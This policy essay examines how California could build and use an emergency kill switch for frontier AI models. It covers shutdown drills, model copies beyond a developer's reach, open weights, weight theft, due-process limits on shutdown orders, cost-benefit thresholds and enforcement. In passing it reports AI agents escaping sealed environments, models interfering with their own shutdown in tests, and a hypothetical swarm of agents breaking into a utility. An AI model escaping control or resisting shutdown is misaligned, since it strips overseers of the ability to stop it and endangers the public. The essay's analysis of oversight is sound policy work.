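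Complying with the rule is fairly cheap. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* gives SEC estimates of 160 staff hours a year for each of 500 brokers, plus $20,500 for outside hardware and software. At the SEC's hourly rate, that comes to about $92,000 a broker. Live drills at an AI company would cost much more, but the company could adopt similar automatic limits at modest expense. For example, software could pause a group of agents as soon as they made more than a set number of connections to unfamiliar outside computers.

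The precedent is weaker for AI because Knight's faulty software did not try to get around the firm's controls, and because a limit on dollars is easier to define than a limit on what an AI agent may do. The market access rule therefore supports using automatic limits and clear instructions for staff, but it provides little evidence about how to stop an AI system that resists.

### What an executive's signature would add

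California has considered a similar certification for AI. According to LegiPlex, an early version of SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The certification would have covered the duty to build a full shutdown capability.

Knight's chief executive signed a certification in March 2012, less than five months before the disaster, but it did not protect the firm. The SEC found the certification defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive had not noticed the wording. He and eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him sincerely believed that the firm complied.

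Neither better wording nor the threat of perjury would have stopped the orders. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and everyone who signed believed the controls were adequate. A severe penalty might even encourage an executive to learn as little as possible about the system's weaknesses.

Having a senior company leader sign off on the switch can make that leader responsible for asking about the drills. The leader can also order repairs that the engineer who found the fault may have no budget for. The signature makes it harder for the company to claim later that its leaders did not know about a problem. But it adds no evidence that the switch works, so it can't replace a verifier's drill.

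The certificate would be more useful if it covered specific facts. The executive could certify that the verifier has received the results of every drill, including the failed ones, and complete lists of the systems that run the model and the faults the company hasn't yet fixed. An outside verifier can't easily tell whether a company has left something off these lists, but a senior executive can order people to check. It would also be easier to prove that an executive signed a false list than a false opinion that the controls are "reasonably designed".

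An annual certificate would soon be out of date. Knight installed the faulty update in late July, so a certificate that was accurate in March would not have covered it. A developer could renew the certificate before it deploys a new model or replaces part of the shutdown system. The executive would then have to ask for the latest drill results while there is still time to delay the change.

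## Which copies of a model a shutdown cannot reach

A shutdown drill covers only the machines a company can reach, so a company can pass every drill while copies of its model keep running elsewhere. Anyone who has the model's weights and enough chips can run it without the developer's help. Before relying on a kill switch, a regulator needs to know where the copies are and who can stop each one.

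### Who can stop each copy

The last column of this table assumes that California adopts the shutdown power proposed in November.

| Where the copy is | What the developer can do | What a cloud company can do | What the state could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own service | Stop it directly | Shut off any machines it rents to the developer | Order the developer to stop it |
| A cloud partner's service | Ask the partner to stop it | Stop it directly | Order the developer to use its contract rights, or order the partner if the law covers it |
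| A customer's own hardware | Withhold updates, let a license expire or sue | Usually nothing | Order the developer to do these things, or go to the customer |
| Anywhere, after the developer publishes the weights | Take down its own download page and warn users | Delete files it hosts and close accounts it knows are running the model | Act against operators it can find |
| A thief's machines | Report the theft and help trace the files | Close the thief's account if it can identify it | Investigate, prosecute and seize machines |
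| A rival's model, trained on the original's outputs | Ban the accounts that collect the outputs | Treat it as it would any other model | Order the rival to stop it, if the law covers the rival |

Anthropic did not need anyone else's permission to withdraw Fable 5 from its own service in June. But Amazon's Bedrock service also sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, and Amazon's documentation describes running such models in accounts that their developers cannot enter. To shut those copies down, Anthropic would need Amazon to act, or would need to have arranged a command with Amazon in advance. A good shutdown drill would therefore include the cloud partner and time its response.

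Some customers want to run models in their own buildings. Google sells a version of Gemini that can run in a customer's data center with no outside connection, and IBM's *Governed AI Services* advertises a way to host models inside a customer's "sovereign boundary". Armies and banks buy such products partly to keep outsiders from reading their data or cutting off their service, and a remote shutdown switch would defeat that purpose.

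As a compromise, a developer could encrypt the weights and require a new key every 30 days. If it refused to renew the key, the model would stop after 15 days on average, which is too slow for an emergency but better than not stopping at all. A customer's staff can also leak a copy. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models.

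Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can delete only the copies it hosts. A single server can run a large open model. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up one terabyte, and a server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. At $2 per chip per hour, renting that server costs $16 an hour. The cloud company renting it out usually does not know which model the customer is running.

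Stolen weights are even harder to reach, because nobody knows where to look for them. The thief may be an employee; in October 2026, OpenAI caught one planting a physical bug, and Zvi Mowshowitz wondered in *AI #190* how many more spies there were. A developer can do little after a leak. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

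A rival can also reproduce much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Banning the accounts involved prevents further copying but does not affect a model the rival has already trained. That model may not have the fault that caused the original's shutdown, but it may also lack the original's safeguards. SB 1047's shutdown duty would not have covered it as a derivative, because the bill's list of derivatives included only actual copies.

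### The dispute over open weights

A hospital or startup can run an open model without sending its data to anyone or paying for each request, and researchers can examine the weights directly. Nobody can withdraw the model from them either, and many supporters of open weights consider the lack of a shutdown switch part of the appeal.

Opponents of SB 1047 thought the bill would end such releases. Critics feared it would "squash the open-source AI community", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, which names Fei-Fei Li as a prominent opponent. Li, who co-led the state's 2025 report, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that developers would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might later delete.

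Li wrote before the final amendments, when a company might still have had to shut down published copies it did not control. The only sure way to comply would have been not to publish the model. The fear that published copies would be deleted had less basis, because a developer cannot erase a file from someone else's disk.

Later that month, legislators limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. The change mostly answered Li's objection to the switch, but it exempted the copies that are hardest to recall. A company that published its model's weights would have needed a switch only for its own services, just like a company that kept an equally dangerous model private.

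Mowshowitz considers this kind of compromise impossible to sustain. *AI #179 Part 2* discusses the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that resembles SB 53 but adds an emergency shutdown power, and argues that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model under all circumstances. That seems right if an open model can cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, lawmakers can leave open models alone and still have an effective law.

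The argument over the kill switch also drew attention away from a stricter part of SB 1047. The version the California Legislature passed prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Before training, developers had to plan tests that accounted for later modifications, including ones that removed safeguards. An open model has trouble passing such a test because anyone who downloads it can train away its refusals. This rule was probably a bigger threat than the kill switch to companies that wanted to publish powerful models.

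The dispute resumed in July 2026, when more than 50 companies signed a letter calling open-weight models essential to American leadership in AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, interpreted the letter in its newsletter *AISN #78* as a response to the federal government's concerns about Chinese models. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many users would presumably download Chinese models, which California is much less likely to be able to test before release.

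In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects that without intervention, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models on consumer hardware. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish its weights. An open model would need more work to meet that standard, because its developer can't rely on monitoring users or withdrawing the model later.

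### How far behind open models are

The week a federal order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive license. Days later, another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian wrote that these releases did not prove that open models had caught up with Mythos, but did show that such abilities had spread beyond one American model. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has long supported open software.

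In December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind the best closed ones. The size of that gap limits how long a shutdown can keep a dangerous ability out of general use. If the gap is six months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January will be available to download around July, even if the developer turns its own model off in February. The delay could still be useful if software companies used it to fix the flaws the model can exploit.

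According to Al Bayan, the Government Operations Agency acknowledges in the November report that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The four levels of the agency's risk containment protocol apply mainly to copies that the developer runs or can cut off. In practice, this is similar to the limit legislators put into SB 1047.

For models with published weights, the agency would have to rely on the rest of its plan. Verifiers would assess models during training and development, so they could examine a model before its developer published the weights. The legislature would still have to decide whether a developer must pass that assessment before publishing. It could also require a wider margin of safety for these models, since developers can't fix faults in copies people have already downloaded.

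### Steps before release and protection against theft

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can withdraw the model the same day. Once it has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the copies other people have downloaded. Before publishing, the developer should therefore test the model as a hostile user would run it, with its refusals trained away and with tools attached. It could also offer the model only through its own service for the first six months. If users found a serious problem during that time, the developer would still control every copy, unless somebody had stolen one. Supporters of open weights would dislike the delay, but it is a much smaller restriction than a ban.

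Even if a developer is careful, someone can steal a model's weights, and a shutdown cannot reach the stolen copy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review first published in 2024 and since updated, developers commit in their policies to protecting weights more strongly as models approach dangerous capabilities. SB 1047 would have required developers to put reasonable protections in place before training began, including protections against skilled and well-funded attackers. SB 53 only requires large developers to follow the protections they describe in their own frameworks.

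Because model weights are large files, a developer can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. At 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, which gives the security team more time to notice. The limit is practical because a model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic to protect its weights. The method does not work against an employee who carries the weights out on a drive, so the developer also has to restrict physical access to the machines.

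The November proposals would require a report of stolen weights within 48 hours. A report can't bring the weights back, but the state could use it to warn cloud companies and likely targets. The Government Operations Agency also recommends state security standards that refer to national and international ones, according to CalMatters. These standards could achieve more than the reporting rule, because developers would have to meet them before any theft. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, and a model might someday copy itself to outside machines, so the agency would also have independent experts check periodically for both dangers.

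### Whether a partial switch gives false assurance

Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security also applies to a kill switch that reaches only some copies of a model. Officials who believe they can turn off a dangerous model may spend less on protecting hospitals and power grids from the copies they can't reach.

Krikorian makes a similar argument about the June shutdown, which he thinks created some friction and delay but did not provide safety. He cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten tries and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. If one company turns off its model, an attacker may find another that is nearly as good.

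Defenders of a switch can reply that most use of the strongest models runs through the developers' own services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their best models. The Center for AI Safety reports that Claude models hacked into three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, starting as early as April. Those models, like the ones OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face, were legally under their developers' control, so a shutdown duty would have covered them. Tech Policy Press, while arguing for rules on open models, accepts that some of the most disturbing incidents involved closed ones.

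This reply is convincing for accidents. The agents most likely to cause serious trouble by escaping probably run on the strongest models, and for now their developers can usually turn those models off. The reply is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose a model that nobody can turn off. No developer's switch would have stopped the University of Toronto worm, which ran on publicly available models. A switch that reaches 95% of a model's use might therefore prevent far less than 95% of the harm criminals could do with it. The reply will also become weaker if open models catch up with the strongest ones.

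The risk of false assurance is a good reason to fund other defenses, but not to leave closed models without a switch. The legislature could reduce the risk by requiring each developer to tell its verifier about every copy it has handed over, including who can stop it and how long that would take. A developer might be able to stop its own service in five minutes and its cloud partners' copies in an hour, but have no way to stop 40 installations on customers' hardware. Officials who knew this before an emergency would be less likely to assume that the switch could stop every copy.

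## How a state shutdown order would work

California has no law specifically for developers that could stop a dangerous model but refuse to. The Government Operations Agency proposed one in its November report. The agency gave only an outline, and lawmakers could not introduce bills with the details until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

### From the alarm to the inquiry

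Suppose that in the Saturday case, the 300 agents move from the outside firm's servers to the control systems of an electric utility. The developer's executives think the alarm is mistaken and refuse to pause the agents.

Officials would need a credible reason to expect an imminent catastrophe or a major loss of control before they could issue a shutdown order. Al Bayan gives threats to life and major cyberattacks as examples. The break-in at the utility would probably meet this test. The earlier copying of files probably would not, although a lawyer could argue that 300 agents attacking an outsider is already a major loss of control.

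The developer would be responsible first for containing the problem, and the state could step in only if the developer could not or would not. If the developer refuses, its controls still work, so officials can order it to use them. If the controls have failed, that order would achieve nothing, and the state would need the power to order someone else to act, such as the cloud company that rents out the machines.

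A bill would also have to define refusal, because executives could keep asking for another hour without ever refusing, while their AI agents keep running. A deadline would help. For example, officials could treat a developer as unwilling if it had not contained the danger within 30 minutes of the state's first call.

The agency did not say which official would make the decision. The governor has the most authority and answers to voters, but is the most political choice. The Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports and handles disasters at all hours, though it probably has few people who can assess an AI model. The legislature could let a duty officer there order a short pause of particular AI agents, and require the governor's approval for any order that cuts off public access.

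Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that deals with the danger, with a full shutdown as the last resort. In the Saturday case, pausing the agents and canceling their passwords would probably be enough, and customers would notice nothing. To choose well, officials would need to know what the developer's controls can do, and for that they would have to rely on the company's risk containment protocol and the verifier's latest drill results. If these were out of date, officials might order a full shutdown because it was the only measure they trusted.

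The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court considered any challenge, so a developer that thought it was mistaken would have to comply while contesting it. If the order had no expiry date, the developer would have to go to court to end it and would lose money in the meantime. Having the order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it seems the better protection, because officials would have to take their evidence to court even if the developer was afraid to fight the government.

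Afterward, the Office of Emergency Services would hold an inquiry, which should examine the officials' decision as well as the developer's conduct. If one of the office's own officers had issued the order, the office would be investigating itself, so someone outside it should review that decision.

### Corrective orders and the cap on automated research

Most problems at an AI company are not emergencies. If a developer's monitoring caught 85% of a verifier's staged escape attempts when the standard required 95%, the state could issue a corrective order to fix it, and the developer could contest the order before it took effect. The developer might show that the staged attempts were unrealistic, or that the repair would take three months instead of one. Waiting a few weeks for a hearing does little harm if no AI agents are attacking anyone.

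A corrective order can still be serious. Wiblin says developers would have to prove they comply with the rules, and a court could bar those that couldn't from developing any more models until they did. This might harm a company that depends on releasing a better model every few months more than a weekend's shutdown would.

Officials might be tempted to call an ordinary violation an emergency, because an emergency order lets them skip the hearing. A strict trigger for shutdown orders would prevent this. If a developer's monitoring is poor but its agents are behaving normally, the state should have to use a corrective order.

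The agency also proposed a standby power over recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as taking place "without human input". Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged that the risk had become unacceptable, it could cap that share. Unlike a shutdown order, which responds to a particular imminent danger, a cap would slow down this kind of research before anything had gone wrong.

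The cap would be hard to draft because a developer could meet a percentage limit without reducing its research. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 15,000 of them, or 15%, for automated research. If the state caps that share at 10%, the developer can either move 5,000 of those chips to other work or buy another 50,000 chips for serving customers. If it buys more, the 15,000 research chips become 10% of the new total, and the research continues as before. A limit on the total amount of computing power would avoid this problem, though the state would have to revise it as chips improved.

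Wiblin warns that companies could also get around the cap by calling research something else. A model that fixes a bug in the training software is doing both ordinary programming and a small piece of AI research. The governor's phrase would make a poor legal definition, because a company could have an employee approve each step and argue that there was human input.

Quarterly reports may be too slow as well. A developer that moved thousands of chips to automated research on 1 April would not have to report it until after the end of June. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible as early as the summer of 2027. If that is roughly right, the law should require developers to report large shifts within days. The state could still give them a hearing before imposing a cap, unless the danger was immediate enough to justify a shutdown order.

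### Why courts allow some orders before a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking a person's or company's property without due process, which usually means giving the owner notice and a hearing first. A shutdown order would stop a developer from using a very valuable asset without any hearing, and Wiblin lists due process among the most likely grounds for a legal challenge. But for more than a century, the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions in emergencies.

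In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad. When the warehouse company refused to hand them over, the city blocked deliveries to and from the warehouse. The company argued that the poultry was in cold storage, so there was time for a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the city could seize and destroy rotten food without first holding a hearing. If the inspectors were wrong, the owner could sue them afterward, and they would have to prove that the food had been unfit to eat.

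*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is closer to the California proposal because it concerned an order to stop operating. Federal law required inspectors to halt a mine immediately if it endangered public health or safety, or if they could reasonably expect it to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. A lower court had found these criteria too subjective. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that protecting public health and safety can justify acting before a hearing and that the criteria were specific enough to limit the inspectors.

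The mining companies pointed out that inspectors had issued some orders by mistake. The Court answered that the review process had worked, because officials later overturned those orders. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A stop order expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.

*Hodel* should be encouraging for California's drafters, and the mining law has wording they could use. It treats a danger as imminent if people could reasonably be expected to suffer substantial physical harm before the operator could fix the problem. An AI law could similarly treat a danger as imminent if serious harm is likely before an ordinary hearing could take place. Courts would find this test much easier to apply than the word "imminent" alone.

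The speed of review also matters. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer without a hearing after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. But it ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterward. A California law that promised court review without setting a deadline could have the same flaw.

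A developer would have more trouble recovering its losses from a mistaken order than the Chicago warehouse, which could sue the inspectors for the value of its poultry. The developer might lose hundreds of millions of dollars, more than any official could pay, and California law generally protects public employees from lawsuits over discretionary decisions. The legislature could create a state fund to compensate developers for orders that officials issued without a reasonable basis. The fund should not have to pay just because a danger turned out to be a false alarm, since that would punish officials for decisions that were sensible when they made them.

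### When an order is worth its cost

An order makes sense if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it causes:

probability of the catastrophe × size of the harm × share the order would avert > cost of the outage

To find the lowest probability that justifies an order, divide the cost of the outage by the harm the order would avert if the danger is real. Suppose that an attack would do $1 billion in damage, a shutdown would avert half of it, and the outage would cost $50 million:

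$50 million ÷ ($1 billion × 0.5) = 0.10, or 10%

Officials should therefore order a shutdown if they think the chance of the attack is above 10%, even if they think it probably won't happen.

The threshold rises if hospitals or utilities depend on the model. A hospital that uses it to sort urgent messages may respond to some patients too late, and a utility may have to send crews to do work that software had been doing. If these effects add $100 million to the cost of the outage, the threshold becomes 30%. Moving these customers to an earlier version of the model would reverse most of the increase.

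| Order | Cost | Share of $1 billion harm averted | Lowest probability that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full shutdown, no essential services affected | $50 million | 50% | 10% |
| Full shutdown, hospitals and utilities lose service | $150 million | 50% | 30% |
| Full shutdown, hospitals and utilities moved to an earlier version | $70 million | 50% | 14% |
| Full shutdown, but attackers can switch to another model | $50 million | 10% | 50% |
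| Pause of the agents only | $5 million | 40% | 1.25% |

The last row shows why the least restrictive measure is usually the right place to start. Once officials have paused the agents, a full shutdown that affects no essential services would avert only another 10% of the harm, or $100 million, for an extra $45 million. The shutdown would be worthwhile only if they thought the attack was at least 45% likely. If $10 billion were at stake, that threshold would fall to 4.5%.

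How long a shutdown order lasts can matter as much as what it stops. At $55 million in lost revenue a day, as in the earlier example, a 19-day outage would cost a developer about $1 billion. If the shutdown could prevent only half of a $1 billion harm, an outage that expensive would not be justified even if the harm were certain. Lost revenue overstates the cost to society, because many customers can use a rival's model instead. But officials should still have to justify an order again about three days after issuing it.

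Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely in an emergency. Deaths are also hard to put into the formula, although federal agencies routinely do this when they write safety rules. The calculation is most useful beforehand, because officials can work out which customers a shutdown would hurt most and how to protect them. It also shows that the first question in an emergency is how much of the harm a shutdown would prevent.

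### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The federal order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the closest real example of a government shutdown order. It differed from California's proposal in important ways; for one, no agents had escaped. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. This one could have let people use Fable 5 to find flaws in software. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

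The Commerce Department acted under export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from particular countries, such as Russia and China, and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the department did not identify any military-intelligence use in the letter.

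It is also doubtful that anything was exported. Under the regulations, a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreign national in the United States. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce bureau that writes these rules has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

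The government's best response is probably that a foreign company could train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as this kind of export.

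*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear. Harvard Law Review seems to have the better argument about ordinary users. The government's case was stronger for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the order also covered, because some of them may work directly with the model weights. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued the government over the order on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions a week later.

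The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it let a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and public access began to return the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks in the two models and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones.

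The order also affected OpenAI, which never received one itself. Under government pressure, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 model to a preview for partners the administration had approved. Once a government has shut down one model, it may not need to issue another order, because companies will take its requests more seriously.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone.

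Rozenshtein concluded that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). California's proposal would supply much of what is missing, including a trigger, a requirement to let the developer act first, and an inquiry afterward. It would also include court review, whereas Congress has exempted export controls from most of the law companies ordinarily use to challenge agency decisions.

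The Fable order would have had trouble meeting California's test. A narrow jailbreak that might help people find software flaws is a real concern, but it is hard to call it an imminent catastrophe on the evidence Anthropic says it received. Anthropic and the government also disagreed about whether the company was willing to fix the problem. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In California, an order's legality could depend on this disagreement, so both sides would need good records of their calls.

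### Political misuse and hesitation

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the Fable order. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. The day after the order, the Pentagon's chief information officer posted that some things were more important than "pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's plan to go public.

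None of this proves that the order was retaliation. LBC reported that relations had been improving in parts of the government, and according to Kessler, officials were responding to a risk. But the department issued the order in a secret letter, so outsiders had little way to check its reasons.

A California governor could misuse a shutdown power in similar ways. The state's attorney general is suing OpenAI, and its governors sometimes run for president. A governor could threaten a company with an order to win an unrelated concession, or issue one to look tough before an election. The threat would work even if a court would eventually overturn the order, because a few days offline can do a developer so much harm.

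The California legislature can make this harder by requiring officials to put their reasons in writing when they issue the order and to publish them within days, with sensitive details removed. It could also say that a developer only has to fix the danger that led to the order before its model can return. Anthropic's promise about future models went beyond the flaw that had worried officials. These rules would make it easier for a judge to recognize and end a bad order, though they would not stop a determined governor from issuing one.

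Officials may also fail to use the power when they should. At the 10% threshold in the example, nine out of ten justified orders would turn out to have been unnecessary. Officials would have a strong personal reason to wait for more evidence, because everyone would notice the outage but few would recognize the disaster that might have happened without it.

California has experience with precautionary shutdowns. In October 2019, the utility PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses to keep its lines from starting wildfires in high winds. Many customers were furious, including people who relied on medical equipment at home, and state regulators later penalized the company for handling the shutoffs badly. Utilities still use shutoffs, but they have made them smaller and given better warnings. An AI regulator could practice with small, targeted orders before it needs a large one.

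Clear triggers would also help. For example, the state could decide in advance that agents inside a utility's control systems justify an immediate pause. The official on duty would then only have to confirm that this had happened, not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The inquiry should judge the decision by what the official knew at the time.

The remedies for misuse and hesitation conflict to some extent. Requiring more signatures makes a politically motivated order less likely but also makes a timely one harder to get. The best compromise is probably to let one official stop the agents, but require a judge's agreement to keep them stopped for more than a few days.

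### Going to court first

Anthropic prefers a different arrangement. Two days before the Fable order, it called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. After the order, it repeated that call but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

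The events of June help explain why Anthropic would want a court-first rule. A judge would have asked the Commerce Department for more than verbal evidence. Judges can be wrong, but they don't have presidential ambitions and usually have no quarrel with the company. The rule also prevents an outage for customers if the government's case is weak.

Requiring a judge's approval would delay a shutdown, though perhaps less than it seems. Courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before the other side can respond. California already requires its courts to keep a judge available at all times to approve emergency protective orders by telephone in domestic violence cases. The state could do the same for AI emergencies, preferably with judges who have some technical training. But if a judge approves an order after a 20-minute call with state officials, the developer gets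 little more protection than if an official had acted alone.

A fuller hearing gives better protection but can cost more than it saves. Suppose that the chance of the $1 billion attack is 20%. An immediate shutdown averts half the damage and costs $50 million, so its expected benefit is:

0.2 × $500 million − $50 million = $50 million

Now suppose that a hearing would establish for certain whether the danger was real, so the state would shut down the model only if it was. If 30% of the damage could still be averted when the hearing ended, the expected benefit would be:

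0.2 × ($300 million − $50 million) = $50 million

The two approaches are then equally good. If less than 30% of the damage could still be averted after a hearing, the state should act first, even though the hearing would have been perfectly accurate. In the Saturday case, where the agents take a step every ten seconds, an ordinary hearing would almost certainly take too long. In the case of the Fable jailbreak, where Anthropic and the government went on to negotiate for more than two weeks, a hearing beforehand would probably have been worth the wait.

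A court-first law would also have to say what the government must prove. In most civil cases, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If the state had to show that a catastrophe would probably happen, it could not act on a 20% chance, although it should according to the calculation. It could act on that chance if it only had to show that a serious *risk* probably existed. The summary of Anthropic's draft uses the word "risk", which suggests the easier test, but a cautious judge might still read "imminent" as requiring near certainty.

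California could combine the two approaches by letting officials order a pause of up to 72 hours on their own and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. The 72-hour limit is stricter than the mining law in *Hodel*, which let an order stand for 30 days without a hearing. It would still give the state enough time to stop the agents, and the developer would get a judge's decision after three days instead of negotiating for 19 days, as Anthropic did. The law would have to bar officials from issuing a new 72-hour order on the same evidence when the first one ran out, because they could otherwise keep extending the pause without a judge's approval.

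## Penalties, lawsuits and federal challenges

A shutdown order would stop a model only if the developer obeyed it. Whether the developer obeyed would depend on what California could do to a company that refused, and on whether courts and Congress left the state's rules in place.

### Who can enforce what today

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

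Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but SB 53 sets no fine for them if they fail to carry them out.

| Law | Who can enforce it | What they can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, duties to publish, report and tell the truth | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, from large frontier developers only |
| SB 53, protection of covered employees | The employee | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees |
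| Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys | Court orders, repayment and up to $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance law | Attorney general and local prosecutors | A court order to end the danger |
| State shutdown power | Nobody, because it is only a proposal | Nothing yet |

A company with annual revenue just above $500 million takes in $1 million in about 17 hours, and one with $20 billion does so in 26 minutes.

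A fine of this size is probably enough to make a company file a routine document on time, but it is a much weaker deterrent when compliance is expensive. Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to withdraw any model that can break into defended networks without human help, and its best model turns out to be able to. The model brings in $55 million in revenue a day, and the company keeps it running for ten more days. If a tenth of the revenue is profit, the company makes $55 million in profit over those days. Even if a court counted each day as a separate violation, which SB 53 doesn't clearly provide for, the penalty would be at most $10 million.

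The company might also escape the penalty altogether. A fine makes the violation unprofitable only if:

chance that the state wins × size of the penalty > profit from the violation

If the state has a 50% chance of winning, the penalty has to exceed $110 million.

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for companies that provide general-purpose models, or up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

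CalMatters lists no new fine among the November report's recommendations, and by 6 December lawmakers had not introduced the bills that might add one. But the court-ordered halt to model development that Wiblin describes would be a far bigger threat than a $1 million fine.

### What else could make a developer obey

A judge can order a company to stop a practice, and the consequences of disobeying are harder to treat as a business expense. Intentionally violating an order under the Unfair Competition Law carries a fine of only $6,000 a day, but a judge can also keep a person in jail until they carry out an order they have refused to follow, or appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of part of a business.

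Lawsuits by victims also put pressure on AI companies. Since January 2026, a company that develops, modifies or uses AI cannot defend itself in a California court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025), Stein and Harris criticized the state's 2025 report for not substantively considering liability. They argued that people need to be able to hold AI companies accountable for injuries, as they can in other industries.

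Liability works best for harms that are common enough to lead to lawsuits and small enough for the developer to pay for. If an accident does $100 billion in damage and the developer has $20 billion, victims can recover at most a fifth of their losses, and the developer has too little reason to prevent the other $80 billion in damage. A near miss can reveal the same danger but may not lead to any damages.

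Executives may respond more to the risk of personal liability. In a June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's effects on users, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In California, a signed certificate about shutdown drills could make such a case easier to bring. But companies often insure their executives or pay their legal costs, which weakens the deterrent unless the law limits these protections.

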